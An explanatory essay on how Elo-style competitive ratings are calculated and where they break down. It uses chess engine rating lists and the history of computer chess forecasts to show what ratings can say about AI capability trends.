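# What competitive rating systems can and cannot tell us about AI capability trends

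## How a competitive rating is calculated and what it measures

A competitive rating is a number fitted to the results of contests so that the difference between two competitors' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. The best-known rating system is named after Arpad Elo, a physics professor who designed it for the United States Chess Federation around 1960. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970, and organisers of football, tennis and online games have since adapted it. In AI, chess engines and Go programs have Elo ratings, public "arenas" rate language models from head-to-head contests, and companies quote their models' ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, to show how well the models solve coding problems.

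Competitive ratings are attractive because they put very different competitors on one scale, and because a program's rating can keep rising after it has beaten every human. To judge whether a 300-point rise represents a known amount of extra ability, we first need to look at how ratings are calculated.

### Expected scores and the running update

Chess federations had rating systems before Elo's, and the ones that survived combined a player's percentage score with the ratings of the opponents. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, objected that a working formula without a derivation probably rests on hidden assumptions, and started instead from a probability model. Elo assumed that a player's performances vary from day to day around an average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. This matched the width of the traditional chess classes,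 within which the weakest player on a good day should play about as well as the strongest on an off day. In this model, the gap between two players' averages determines how often one will outperform the other.

Most users now replace the bell curve with the logistic curve, which is easier to compute and nearly the same shape. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

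where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The 400 is a choice of unit. It makes a 400-point lead equivalent to odds of 10 to 1.

| Rating lead | Expected score, logistic formula | Expected score, FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The right-hand column comes from the regulations of FIDE (2023), which still use a table based on Elo's bell curve. The two curves differ only at large rating gaps. When one player leads by 800 points, the logistic formula gives the weaker player about one point per hundred games, while FIDE's table rounds that player's expected score to zero. The difference hardly matters for club chess, but it matters more when a very strong program plays a much weaker one and the estimate depends on a handful of upsets.

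An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the chance of winning. A player who wins three games in four and loses the fourth scores 0.75, and so does a player who wins half the games and draws the other half. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested the formula on about 2.1 million tournament games and found that equally rated players drew between 35% and 55% of the time, more often at higher levels. The formula also ignores the advantage of moving first, which Berg put at about 35 rating points for White. When the rating gap was large, the weaker player did somewhat better than the formula predicts in games between humans, and worse in games between chess engines. These errors are modest, and Berg judged the formula largely accurate.

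After a game, the difference between the actual score S and the expected score E moves the rating:

R_new = R_old + K(S − E)

A player rated 1500 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)) = 0.24 against a player rated 1700. With K set at 20, a win raises the 1500 player's rating by 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, and lowers the opponent's by the same amount if both have the same K. A loss would lower the 1500 player's rating by only about 5 points, and a draw would raise it by about 5.

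Those unequal stakes make the ratings settle. Suppose the 200-point gap is correct and no games end in draws. The weaker player then gains 15.2 points in 24% of games and loses 4.8 points in the other 76%, so their rating stays the same on average. If the gap is too wide, the weaker player wins more than 24% of the time, and the ratings move closer until gains and losses balance again.

K controls how fast a rating responds to results. A large K lets a rating keep up with a player who is improving, but it also lets a few lucky wins change the rating more. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers until they have completed events with at least 30 games, 20 for most players below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. The same upset would therefore earn a newcomer 30 points and a player who has reached 2400 less than 8. Published ratings depend on the rating body's choice of K as well as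 on results.

### Fitting all the results at once

The running update uses each game once, in order, and keeps only the resulting ratings, so the order of the games can affect the final ratings. If two players start at 1500 with K at 20 and win one game each against each other, the winner of the second game finishes at 1500.6 and the other at 1499.4, although their records are identical. The difference is tiny here, but it grows with K.

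A Bradley–Terry fit removes the effect by calculating all the ratings together. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the method to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928, and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each competitor gets a positive strength s, and the probability that A beats B is s_A/(s_A + s_B). Elo's logistic formula is the same equation on another scale, where a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant.

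*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses a toy game to show what the strengths mean. Each player draws a set number of random numbers, and whoever has the highest one wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two times in three, which is a lead of 120 points. This is true whether the players have one draw and two, or a thousand and two thousand.

To fit the model, one starts with trial ratings, calculates the total score they predict for each competitor against the opponents it played, and adjusts the ratings until every predicted total equals the actual total. Those ratings make the observed results more probable than any others would. For a fixed schedule, the ratings depend only on the competitors' total scores, so beating the champion and losing to a beginner gives a competitor the same rating as losing to the champion and beating the beginner.

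Elo used an approximate procedure of this kind to prepare the first international rating list, and illustrated it with 342 games that Paul Morphy and eight other masters played between 1846 and 1862. Every player starts at 500. Morphy scored 72.6%, which indicates a lead of 171 points over his opponents, so his first estimated rating is 671. His opponents' ratings have also changed, so the calculation has to be repeated. Morphy's next estimates are 664, 689, 685 and 695, and the swings get smaller as the group's ratings become consistent with one another.

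The method needs results that connect the whole group. If some players never lose to any of the rest, no finite rating gap between the two sets fits best, because a wider gap always fits better. The fit also treats each competitor's strength as constant over the period, which is reasonable for a frozen version of a program but not for a teenager who is still improving. The running update can follow changes in strength, but it is less precise when strength is constant. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) describes it as a step-by-step way of estimating the same Bradley–Terry ratings, in which each game moves both players' ratings towards values that would have made the result more likely. According to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), later systems such as Glicko keep Bradley–Terry predictions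 for single games but let each player's ability change over time.

### Performance ratings, error margins and anchors

A performance rating is the rating that would best explain one set of results, taken alone. The usual method takes the opponents' average rating and adds the lead implied by the player's percentage score. Elo gave the example of Lajos Portisch, who scored 10½ out of 15 at Wijk aan Zee in 1975 against opponents who averaged 2527. A 70% score implies a lead of 149 points, so his performance rating was 2676. His ordinary rating rose only from 2635 to about 2643, because it also reflected years of earlier games. A newly released AI system has no earlier results, so a rating that its developer announces at launch is usually closer to a performance rating than to an ordinary one. The calculation also depends on the form of the contest. Codeforces, for instance, uses finishing positions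 among many entrants instead of the results of individual games.

Averaging the opponents' ratings is a shortcut that fails when the opponents differ widely in strength. The exact performance rating is the one at which the player's expected total score equals the actual total. A perfect score has no such rating, because a higher rating always fits it better, so FIDE's conversion table uses a notional difference of 800 points. For newcomers, FIDE adds two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents, so a player who wins all of their first five games against 1600-rated opponents enters the list at about 1966. The same five games would give a different rating under another convention.

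Ratings based on few games are very uncertain. Elo tabulated a standard deviation of about 126 points for a rating based on five games, 52 for thirty and 28 for a hundred, and treated thirty games as the minimum for an established rating. A binomial calculation gives similar errors. After 100 games without draws between equal players, the standard error of the score is 5 percentage points, or roughly 35 rating points, and halving it takes four times as many games.

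The margin of error also widens steeply as results become lopsided. One more win adds 7 points to the estimated lead of a player with 50 wins in 100 games, but 122 points to that of a player with 98. The margin accounts only for chance in the game results. Elo compared rating a player to measuring the position of a cork on moving water with a metre stick that is waving in the wind, because the opponents used as the standard are changing too.

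The results don't determine where the scale starts. Adding 1000 points to every rating in a list leaves R_B − R_A, and therefore every expected score, unchanged. A 2500 player should score 0.24 against a 2700 player, just as a 1500 player should against a 1700 player. Someone has to choose the starting point, and Elo kept a traditional one, with 2000 marking a strong club player.

Researchers who study programs often fix the rating of one competitor, or of a perfect player, as an anchor. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play the board game Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, where an existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly. Jones set the rating of perfect play at zero, so weaker players had negative ratings. Unlike most anchors, perfect play has a meaning outside the group of players, but it still fixes only one point on the scale.

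An anchor also cannot connect two pools, which are sets of competitors rated on their results against one another. If a human chess player and an engine are both rated 2400 on separate lists, their ratings cannot be compared until members of the two pools play each other.

### What the model assumes about gaps

Suppose A scores 75% against B, and B scores 75% against C. A 75% score means odds of 3 to 1, which correspond to a rating gap of 400 × log10(3), or 191 points. A is therefore rated 191 points above B and 382 above C. The formula converts 382 points to an expected score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, which is the product of the two 3-to-1 odds. Rating gaps add along a chain of opponents, or equivalently, the odds multiply. This property is called additivity. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth credit I. J. Good with showing in 1955 that assuming additivity for every chain leads to the Bradley–Terry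 model.

Real opponents' results need not follow the rule that rating gaps add up. Suppose A scores 75% against B and B scores 75% against C, but A scores only 60% against C, perhaps because C's style is awkward for A. A is still the strongest and C the weakest, since A beats B and both beat C. If all three pairs play equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gets that order right and puts A 86 points above B and B 86 points above C. It then predicts 62% for A against B and for B against C, where the true figure is 75%, and 73% for A against C, where the true figure is 60%.

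Worse, the spacing now depends on the schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan proved that whenever results depart from additivity, at least two ways of pairing the players lead to different final ratings, however many games they play. The three players above show how large the effect can be:

| Pairs that play | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 86 | 86 | 172 |
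| A–B and B–C only | 191 | 191 | 382 |
| A–C and B–C only | −120 | 191 | 70 |

In the last row, A and B never play each other, and the fit rates B 120 points higher even though A would beat B in three out of four games. More games with the same pairings would shrink the error margins but would not correct this error.

Elo can misrank players even without an unlucky schedule. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) proves that this can happen in a game with a clear order of strength and a full set of results. In the paper's failing cases, the strongest player beats the others narrowly, while the second-strongest beats the third by a wide margin. Suppose player 1 scores 60% against each of the others, and player 2 scores 90% against player 3. Over one game with each opponent, player 1 expects 1.2 points and player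 2 expects 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. Because Elo ratings are fitted to these totals, player 2 is rated about 25 points above player 1, despite scoring only 40% against player 1.

That ranking is defensible, because player 2 collects more points from this field, and an organiser who wanted the likeliest winner of a long all-play-all tournament should pick player 2. But the rating describes success against a particular field, and it changes if more weak players join. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a second number, for how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. This fixes the example but makes the scale less simple. Their evidence on chess is fairly reassuring about the order of players. In data from the website Lichess, the pairs who had met most often, more than 80 times, fitted a clear ranking, while results from the computer game StarCraft II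 fitted one less well. A clear ranking does not guarantee that the gaps between ratings add up, and a trend line plots those gaps.

### How the same number can change its meaning

*Pool drift* is a change in what a given rating means because the competitors, conditions or contests behind it have changed. It is called *rating inflation* when the same rating represents weaker play than before, and deflation when it represents stronger play. Elo expected chess ratings to deflate normally. Newcomers enter with low ratings, take points from established players as they improve, and retire with more points than they brought, so everyone else's ratings fall unless an administrator adds points back.

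*Compression* occurs when the conditions of play, such as time limits or frequent draws, shrink rating gaps. For example, a player who wins 10 games in 100 and draws the other 90 has scored 55%, a lead of only 35 rating points. *Dilation* is the opposite, a stretching of the gaps. A *ceiling effect* appears when a competitor wins or solves nearly everything, so that further improvement no longer shows in the results and the remaining differences are mostly due to chance.

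*Non-transitivity* means that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. It is a more serious failure than the additivity problems above because no ranking can reproduce a cycle. *Contamination* applies to contests in which competitors solve set problems. It means that a model's training data contained the test problems or their solutions, so a high score may reflect recall.

A rating measures relative success under stated conditions: the field of opponents, the time limit, the rule for counting draws, and, for a program, the amount of computation allowed per move or answer. It does not measure an absolute amount of ability. In Jones's experiments, the distance from random play to perfect play grew by about 500 points with each step up in board size, so the length of the scale depended on the game, not the players. If a new version of a program is rated 120 points above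 the old one in the same pool, it should score two-thirds of the available points in games between them. We need other measurements to find out how much harder a problem the new version can solve, or how much more useful it would be in work that has no opponent.

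## Chess engine rating lists since 1984

Computer chess has the longest rating record of any AI ability. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) published its first list in 1984 and was still issuing new ones in 2023. A second group of volunteers, Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), started in 2005 and has since tested several times as many programs. In early 1995, Genius 3.0, running on a 90 MHz Pentium, was rated 2440 on the SSDF list. The leader in May 2023 was rated 3610. The meaning of a point may vary across that 1,170-point range, depending on how the testers ran their games and linked each year's list to the one before.

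### How the testers run their matches

Göran Grottling, a newspaper journalist, calculated the first Swedish list by hand with a pocket calculator. He told Mally (1990), in *Interview mit dem Interviewer*, that the association's magazine had been printing match results for years and that he wanted to turn them into something any chess player could understand. Members played the games at home on their own machines, giving each program two hours for 40 moves because human Elo ratings were based on games at that time limit. About ten members produced some 90% of the results.

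In a list of questions and answers from about 1995, SSDF described its normal test as a match of 20 games, repeated against as many different opponents as the testers could arrange. They deliberately included old programs, because programmers tuned their opening books (the stored sequences of first moves) to beat current rivals but rarely had older products to practise against. SSDF considered matches between opponents more than 400 points apart meaningless. Each match needed two computers, so that a program could keep calculating during its opponent's turn. SSDF calculated ratings from every game ever played, including those of machines that had long since dropped off the printed list.

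Each entry on the Swedish list was a program running on a particular computer, so the same program had a separate rating on a faster machine. SSDF estimated that doubling the speed added about 70 points. Grottling told Mally that an older figure of 100 came from games the program Belle had played against itself, while nine programs that SSDF had tested at two speeds gained an average of 88 points per doubling. When the testers bought new computers, they played games between the old machines and the new ones to keep both generations in one pool. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rates the program Arasan 23.4 at 3524 on the newest hardware and 3439 on an older machine, a difference of 85 points with no change to the program.

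CCRL instead holds the computation roughly constant. Its main list gives each engine the equivalent of 15 minutes per 40 moves on an Intel i7-4770K desktop processor. Testers with other machines time a standard calculation by the engine Stockfish 10 and adjust the time limit to match. Under an earlier version of the rule, engines on a computer that took 55 seconds to finish the benchmark, rather than 48, got 46 minutes rather than 40. A faster computer therefore does not raise an engine's rating, although an engine that can use several processor cores at once may have a separate multi-core entry.

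CCRL also replaces the engines' own opening books with general-purpose ones, at most 12 moves deep. It turns off learning between games and thinking on the opponent's time. A pair of engines normally plays 30 games, or 60 if the pairing is interesting, and the testers avoid playing any one pair too often. They also try not to pair engines whose ratings differ by about 400 points or more. This saves effort on lopsided games that carry little information, but it means that engines at the top and bottom of the list never play each other, and the rating gap between them is the sum of many smaller gaps.

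The conditions have changed even within one list. Ferdy, in *CCRL Blitz conditions*, records that in January 2020 the blitz list began switching from 40 moves in two minutes to two minutes for the whole game plus one second per move. Games played under both time controls went into the same rating calculation.

Luck also tends to inflate the ratings at the top of the list. In 1989 the chess computer Mephisto Polgar entered the Swedish list at 2057 after 94 games, with a margin of error of 57 points. After 1,693 games its rating was 1973. SSDF denied that newcomers were generally overrated, pointing out that of 28 recent programs half had risen and half had fallen. But most of those that fell had started with high ratings, which SSDF attributed to chance. Selection is a better explanation, because among several strong newcomers, the one with the luckiest early games tends to lead the list.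 A chart of each year's leader therefore tends to show programs while they are overrated. The 2023 leader, Lc0, had played only 297 games.

### Corrections towards human ratings

Since games between computers fix only the gaps within a list, SSDF set the level with several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments, and moved the whole list when the two disagreed. Chessprogramming Wiki's *SSDF* gives the corrections:

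| Year | Change to every rating |
|---|---|
| 1985 | −49, then a further −23 |
| 1986 | −17 to −22 |
| 1987 | about −3 |
| 1988 | about −18 |
| 1989 | about −70 |
| 2000 | −100 |

The cuts up to 1989 total about 180 points. They did not change the gaps between programs, but a chart built from the lists as printed will show drops in years when no program got worse.

Grottling offered Mally two possible reasons for the early cuts. The level might have been too high in 1984, or people might have become used to playing computers, so that an unchanged machine no longer scored as well against them. In the second case, the anchor was changing. It was imprecise in any event, because national rating systems disagreed. In its answers of about 1995, SSDF put American ratings roughly 150 points above Swedish ones, but the version copied from its website in Laight (1999), *Re: Chess Tiger - Is It Really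 2696 ELO?*, put the difference at 50.

Laight was discussing a program that had reached 2696 on the Swedish list, a rating that only 11 people exceeded on FIDE's list. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, replied that if monkeys played only other monkeys, some could easily have ratings over 2800. He accepted the Swedish ratings as valid among computers but saw no connection between them and FIDE ratings. Laight answered that SSDF's games against people did connect the two pools of players.

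There were enough of these games to test the level, though not very precisely. Koroljow (2000), in *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data*, analysed 168 games that programs on fairly modern processors had played against rated humans. The programs won 78, drew 60 and lost 30, the total expected of a single program rated 2542 (95% interval 2504 to 2579). Adding the lead implied by a 64.3% score to the opponents' average of 2419 gives only about 2520, but that shortcut is unreliable here because the opponents' ratings ranged from 2035 to 2795. The 2542 figure averages 30 combinations of program and computer, so it doesn't establish Chess Tiger's own rating. Still, it suggests that 2696 was high for the period and that SSDF's 100-point cut in August 2000 was in the right direction.

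### Why games between engines stretch the gaps

A few months before that cut, Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, had argued that no uniform reduction would work because, by human standards, the top programs' ratings were too high and the bottom programs' ratings were too low. Tomic blamed the similarity of the programs, which all excelled at short-range tactics and were weak at strategy. A program that calculated slightly further was therefore better at the one thing that decided their games. Human players differ in many more ways, and a weakness in one area often offsets a strength in another. Tomic suggested replacing the 400 in Elo's formula with something between 200 and 300 for games between computers. With 250, a 75% score would mean a lead of 119 points instead of 191.

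Estimates of how much engine-only games stretch rating gaps vary. Grottling told Mally that one magazine editor, Enrique Irazoqui, believed they doubled the true gaps, which the Swedish results did not support. Another editor, Larry Kaufman, put the factor at 1.25, and Grottling thought the real effect might be smaller still. A tester in *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* (2020), a discussion on the forum TalkChess, estimated a factor of 1.5 for ratings between 2600 and 3500, but thought the gaps shrank at lower ratings.

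Computer Chess Index (2026) made the most direct comparison by taking engines it had already rated against other engines and entering them on the website Lichess. Two of its bots, which run Stockfish 18 at reduced strength, are 1,656 points apart on the engine scale and 943 apart in Lichess blitz. Across all the bots, engine gaps are about 1.8 times as wide as Lichess gaps. The project has not adopted this conversion, and warns that conditions on Lichess differ from those of controlled matches. In most of these estimates, engine-only games widen the rating gaps among strong programs, but by different amounts.

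Results against people are consistent with this. According to ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans*, the strongest programs of that time scored progressively worse than expected as their rating lead over a human grew beyond 100 points, and better than expected against players above 2600. The human's rating therefore affected a computer's score less than it would have affected another human's.

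The ratings of today's engines can hardly be checked against human play. A person rated 2850, about as strong as any human has been, should score 1.3 points in 100 games against an engine rated 3600 on the human scale. One draw and 99 losses would imply a gap of 920 points, while three draws would imply 727. A match of that length could not place the engine to the nearest hundred points, and nobody has a reason to fund one. The 3600 figure comes from a chain of engine matches that goes back to machines people could still beat. If the factor of 1.5 held all the way up from 2600, an engine listed at 3600 would rate about 3270 against humans.

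The time limits also differ. If either player is rated 2400 or higher, FIDE requires a rated game to give each player at least 120 minutes, assuming the game lasts 60 moves. CCRL's main list allows each engine 15 minutes for 40 moves.

### Drift in the human ratings themselves

SSDF was adjusting its list to a scale that can also drift. Improving newcomers push other players' ratings down, as Elo expected, but they can also add points to the pool, because K differs between players. Suppose a newcomer rated 1400 already plays as well as an established player rated 1700, so each scores 50% against the other. The newcomer's expected score under the formula is only 15%. With a K of 40, the newcomer gains 14 points per game on average. The established player, with a K of 20, loses 7 without having become weaker, and the pool gains 7. A newcomer who enters with too high a rating has the opposite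 effect.

By the early 2020s, ratings below 2000 had deflated enough for FIDE to intervene. On 1 March 2024 it raised each of them by 40% of the distance to 2000, so a player at 1000 went to 1400, one at 1500 to 1700, and one at 1900 to 1940. FIDE also raised the lowest possible rating to 1400. Unlike SSDF's cuts, this changed the gaps between players. The gap between the 1500 and 1900 players shrank from 400 points to 240, which raised the lower-rated player's expected score against the other from 9% to 20%. A chart of club players' ratings across that date would show a jump of up to 400 points unrelated to how they played.

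Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth looked for rating inflation among stronger players by judging their moves instead of their game results. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), they used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate the available moves in each position and compared the player's choice with the best one. They sampled games from 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09 in which both players were rated close to the same round number, such as 2400 or 2500. They skipped the first eight moves, which players often know by heart, and positions in which one side was far ahead.

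Regan and Haworth's model predicts how often a player will choose each move, based on how much worse it is than the best one. Its two adjustable numbers are sensitivity, which describes how well the player notices small differences in value, and consistency, which describes how well the player avoids large mistakes. Fitting the model to the games at each rating level shows how well players at that level played at the time. If ratings had inflated, players rated 2500 in 2006–09 would have chosen worse moves than players rated 2500 in 1976–79. Regan and Haworth found little or no inflation, as the relation between rating and move quality had stayed nearly constant for three decades.

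This is good evidence because the judge was the same for every period. But modern players prepare openings with computers well beyond move eight, so some of their good moves may come from that preparation, which would hide a little inflation. In the 1970s FIDE rated only strong players, so the comparison does not cover the club-level ratings that needed correcting in 2024. The method is also hard to apply to the best engines, because the judge has to be much stronger than the player.

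### One engine, several ratings

The same engine has different ratings on different CCRL lists. The figures below are for Stockfish, an open-source engine that has been at or near the top for years. The first comes from De Billoëz (2026) in the TalkChess discussion *Real engine ELO*, the second from CCRL (2026), and the others from Banks (2026) in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

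| CCRL list | Date | Version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main list, 40 moves in 15 minutes | January 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | about 3600 |
| Blitz, 2 minutes plus 1 second per move | May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1, 8 cores | 3792 |
| Chess324 | September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3829 |
| Chess960, 40 moves in 2 minutes | September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 4093 |

Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements. Chess324 keeps the kings and rooks on their usual squares and shuffles the rest, separately for each side. In September 2026 the engine Reckless 0.9.0 led the Chess960 list with a rating of 4101, eight points ahead of Stockfish 18. CCRL was just starting to test Stockfish 19 at the time.

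De Billoëz thought the 200-point difference between the blitz and main lists meant that at least one was wrong. John Kominek, an engine tester who replied in the discussion, disagreed. The two lists are separate pools, and nobody has played the games that would connect them, so each can describe its own results correctly. At fast time limits, engines make more mistakes, the stronger engine profits from them more often, and rating gaps widen. With more time, both sides play better and the gaps shrink. Stockfish therefore has a lower rating in the slower games, even though it surely plays better chess in them.

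In Kominek's own tests, the gaps in strength between recent Stockfish versions were largest when each engine could examine about 16,000 to 260,000 positions per move. With much less computation than that, the engines were too weak to punish each other's mistakes, and the gaps shrank again. Blitz on powerful tournament hardware allows around two billion positions per move.

### Kominek's test with slower copies

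The lists' rules match engines of similar strength, so large rating gaps between engines depend on results against intermediate opponents. Kominek ran an experiment on New Year's Day 2023 that shows how badly this can go wrong. He described it three years later in De Billoëz's discussion, partly from memory.

Kominek took several versions of Stockfish and limited each to a fixed number of positions per move, doubling the limit at each step. Up to 2^18, or about 262,000 positions, every version at every setting played all the others within about 1,000 points of it, which gave the lower part of the scale a dense network of results. Kominek anchored the scale by fixing an older engine, Gaviota 1.0, at its rating on CCRL's main list. Above 2^18, each version played only copies of itself at other settings, up to 2^29, or about 537 million positions per move. Each match had 648 games, one with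 each colour from each of Chess324's 324 starting positions. Versions at settings in the middle of the range played several faster and slower copies of themselves, but one at the very top might have only a single match.

Stockfish 10 and 11 evaluate positions with hand-written rules. Stockfish 12 introduced a small neural network for this, and later versions kept it. As the limit rose, the ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4000 with no sign of levelling off, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 rose more slowly, converged and levelled off near 3600.

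These ratings put the versions in the wrong order. They predict that Stockfish 10 would win over 90% of the points against Stockfish 15.1 if both examined 2^29 positions per move, but Kominek had no doubt that Stockfish 15.1 would easily win. Stockfish 10 was also rated above Stockfish 11 at the top settings, but when Kominek later played them against each other at 2^29 positions per move, Stockfish 11 won 123 games, drew 475 and lost 50, a lead of 39 rating points.

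The ratings measured how well each version beat slower copies of itself. Stockfish 10 and 11 kept making mistakes that a faster copy could exploit, so the faster copy scored well at every doubling. In one match, Stockfish 11 at 2^29 scored 56.4% against itself at 2^28, a lead of 45 points. Eleven doublings at that rate add up to nearly 500 points, and no other engine was playing at those settings, so the total could not be checked against other opponents. The newer versions played better and left their faster copies fewer mistakes to exploit, which made them look weaker in these ratings.

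More games of the same kind would not have helped. Kominek concluded that weak connections between versions can produce systematic errors much larger than the published margins, and that testers should link each version to as many others as possible, above and below it. CCRL's rule against testing any one pair too often helps in the same way. Ratings that a developer calculates only from a system's games against its own earlier versions lack this protection.

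### The cap that draws create

Kominek traced the flattening near 3600 to draws. From some of the 324 starting positions, the newer versions could always draw, however strong the opponent.

Suppose an engine always draws 80% of its games and loses the rest. It scores 40%, and its opponent 60%. The opponent's lead is 400 × log10(0.6/0.4), or 70 points. A perfect player could not do any better, because the other 80% of games are out of reach. In general, if the weaker side can secure a share d of draws, it can trail by at most 400 × log10((2 − d)/d) points:

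| Share of games the weaker side can always draw | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 191 |
| 80% | 70 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 17 |

This compresses the ratings. An engine may become much better at finding wins in difficult positions, or need far less time to find the same moves, and still gain only a few points against opponents that rarely lose. Even much weaker engines can get draws. Peter Berger, another participant in the discussion, likes to play the newest engines against Crafty at slow time limits from the normal starting position, and Crafty always gets a draw within about ten games. One draw and nine losses would imply a rating gap of about 510 points, however large the gap on the lists.

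Testers respond by choosing unbalanced openings, which make draws less likely. These give one side a clear advantage, often worth about one pawn, and each pair of engines plays every opening twice with colours reversed. The stronger engine can then win with the better side and draw with the worse one. If the advantage is too large, each engine wins with the better side, and testers again can't tell which is stronger. Stefan Pohl, who runs his own rating list, publishes collections of openings with advantages in a narrow range around one pawn, where the result is least certain.

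Kominek measured how well different openings separate the same engines. He compared the ten highest-rated engines in his data with 12 others rated about 160 points lower overall, and calculated the rating gap between the two groups for each of 324 starting positions. The gap ranged from 84 to 244 points. Games from the position with the smallest gap were drawn 81% of the time, compared with 52% for the position with the largest. The normal starting position of chess had the third-smallest gap. Several of the positions with the largest gaps were close to balanced, so a position did not need to favor one side to separate the engines well.

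Kominek also noted that counting the two colour-reversed games as a single result raises the cap. If the weaker engine draws each game with probability 80%, independently, it draws both games in 64% of pairs and loses the other 36%. The stronger engine then scores 68%, a lead of 131 rating points, compared with 70 when the same games are counted separately. A developer can therefore make the same improvement look larger or smaller by choosing the openings or the unit of scoring.

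### Whether a jointly fitted list can inflate

In De Billoëz's discussion, Pohl and Kominek disagreed about whether computer ratings inflate. Pohl held that they always do, at any time limit, and cited SSDF's repeated rating cuts as proof. Kominek answered that inflation belongs to human lists, where each game updates the previous ratings and newcomers bring points into the pool. Engine lists calculate all ratings at once from all the results, so they have no stock of points that could grow. For these lists, Kominek would speak only of compression and dilation. On this view, SSDF's cuts were attempts to match a different pool.

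Kominek is right that a program from 2018 still plays as it did then, given the same computer and time limit, and that a joint fit doesn't start from its old rating. But the meaning of a rating can still change. When Kominek fitted his whole database and then the older and newer Stockfish versions separately, he found that games involving versions up to 11 stretched the rating scale and games involving later versions compressed it, with the combined list falling between the two. SSDF had seen something similar around 1995, when the rating gap between its top and bottom computers shrank as more games came in, and suspected a flaw in Elo's system.

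A jointly fitted list can inflate, in the sense that the same number comes to represent weaker play, if the mix of engines changes in a way that widens the gaps above the anchor. It can deflate just as easily, and deflation is more likely for modern engines as draws become more common at the top. Either way, the ratings of old programs shift when new ones join. Subtracting a constant from the whole list, as SSDF did in 2000, cannot correct this because the error grows with distance from the anchor.

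## Forecasting computer chess from its rating trend

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in May 1997. People had been predicting such a win for forty years, at first without any ratings to use. The best machines' ratings rose fairly steadily for most of that time, so a straight line through them might have predicted the date better than the experts did. How much better depends on when the forecaster drew the line and on what kept the ratings rising.

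### Forecasts without ratings

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Simon had written the address with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their evidence at length. One program could find proofs of theorems, another played fair checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. None of this showed how well the chess programs played or how fast they were improving,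 and the chess forecast was thirty years too early.

David Levy's bet began at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. According to Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, lost a friendly game to Levy, then the Scottish champion, and remarked that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 against it, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that £500 was more than half his annual salary. A few weeks before the party, he had easily beaten a chess program. Seymour Papert of MIT, who joined the bet later, thought five years would be enough for a program to beat Levy. The stakes eventually reached £1,250.

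Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* records. Ratings would have made him a clear favourite by then. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives Levy's rating as 2380, and Chess 4.7 and its relatives were only just reaching 2000. A player who trails by 380 points should score about 10%. Nobody could have done this calculation in 1968 without knowing how fast the programs would improve.

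### A straight line through the milestones

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), by the team behind Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, lists enough milestones to show what a linear forecast would have predicted at different times. It dates the first program at the level of an average tournament player, about 1500, to around 1966. Moravec's *Robot* (1998) provides an earlier starting point, putting computer chess at 800 in 1956. The table extends a line from each milestone to 2800, roughly Kasparov's rating in 1990.

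| Date of forecast | Best machine | Rating | Average gain per year | Line reaches 2800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | MacHack | 1500 | 70 (since 1956) | 1985 |
| 1979 | Northwestern University's Chess series | 2000 | 38 (since 1966) | 2000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 | 41 (since 1966) | 1998 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 | 44 (since 1966) | 1996 |

The 1966 line gives a date twelve years too early, because progress after 1966 was little more than half as fast as the two early points suggest. It would also have put a program level with Levy in late 1978, within months of his deadline, making his bet look about even. The forecasts from 1979 onwards are close. Starting the line at Moravec's 800 instead moves the last three forecasts to 1994 or 1995, which is still close.

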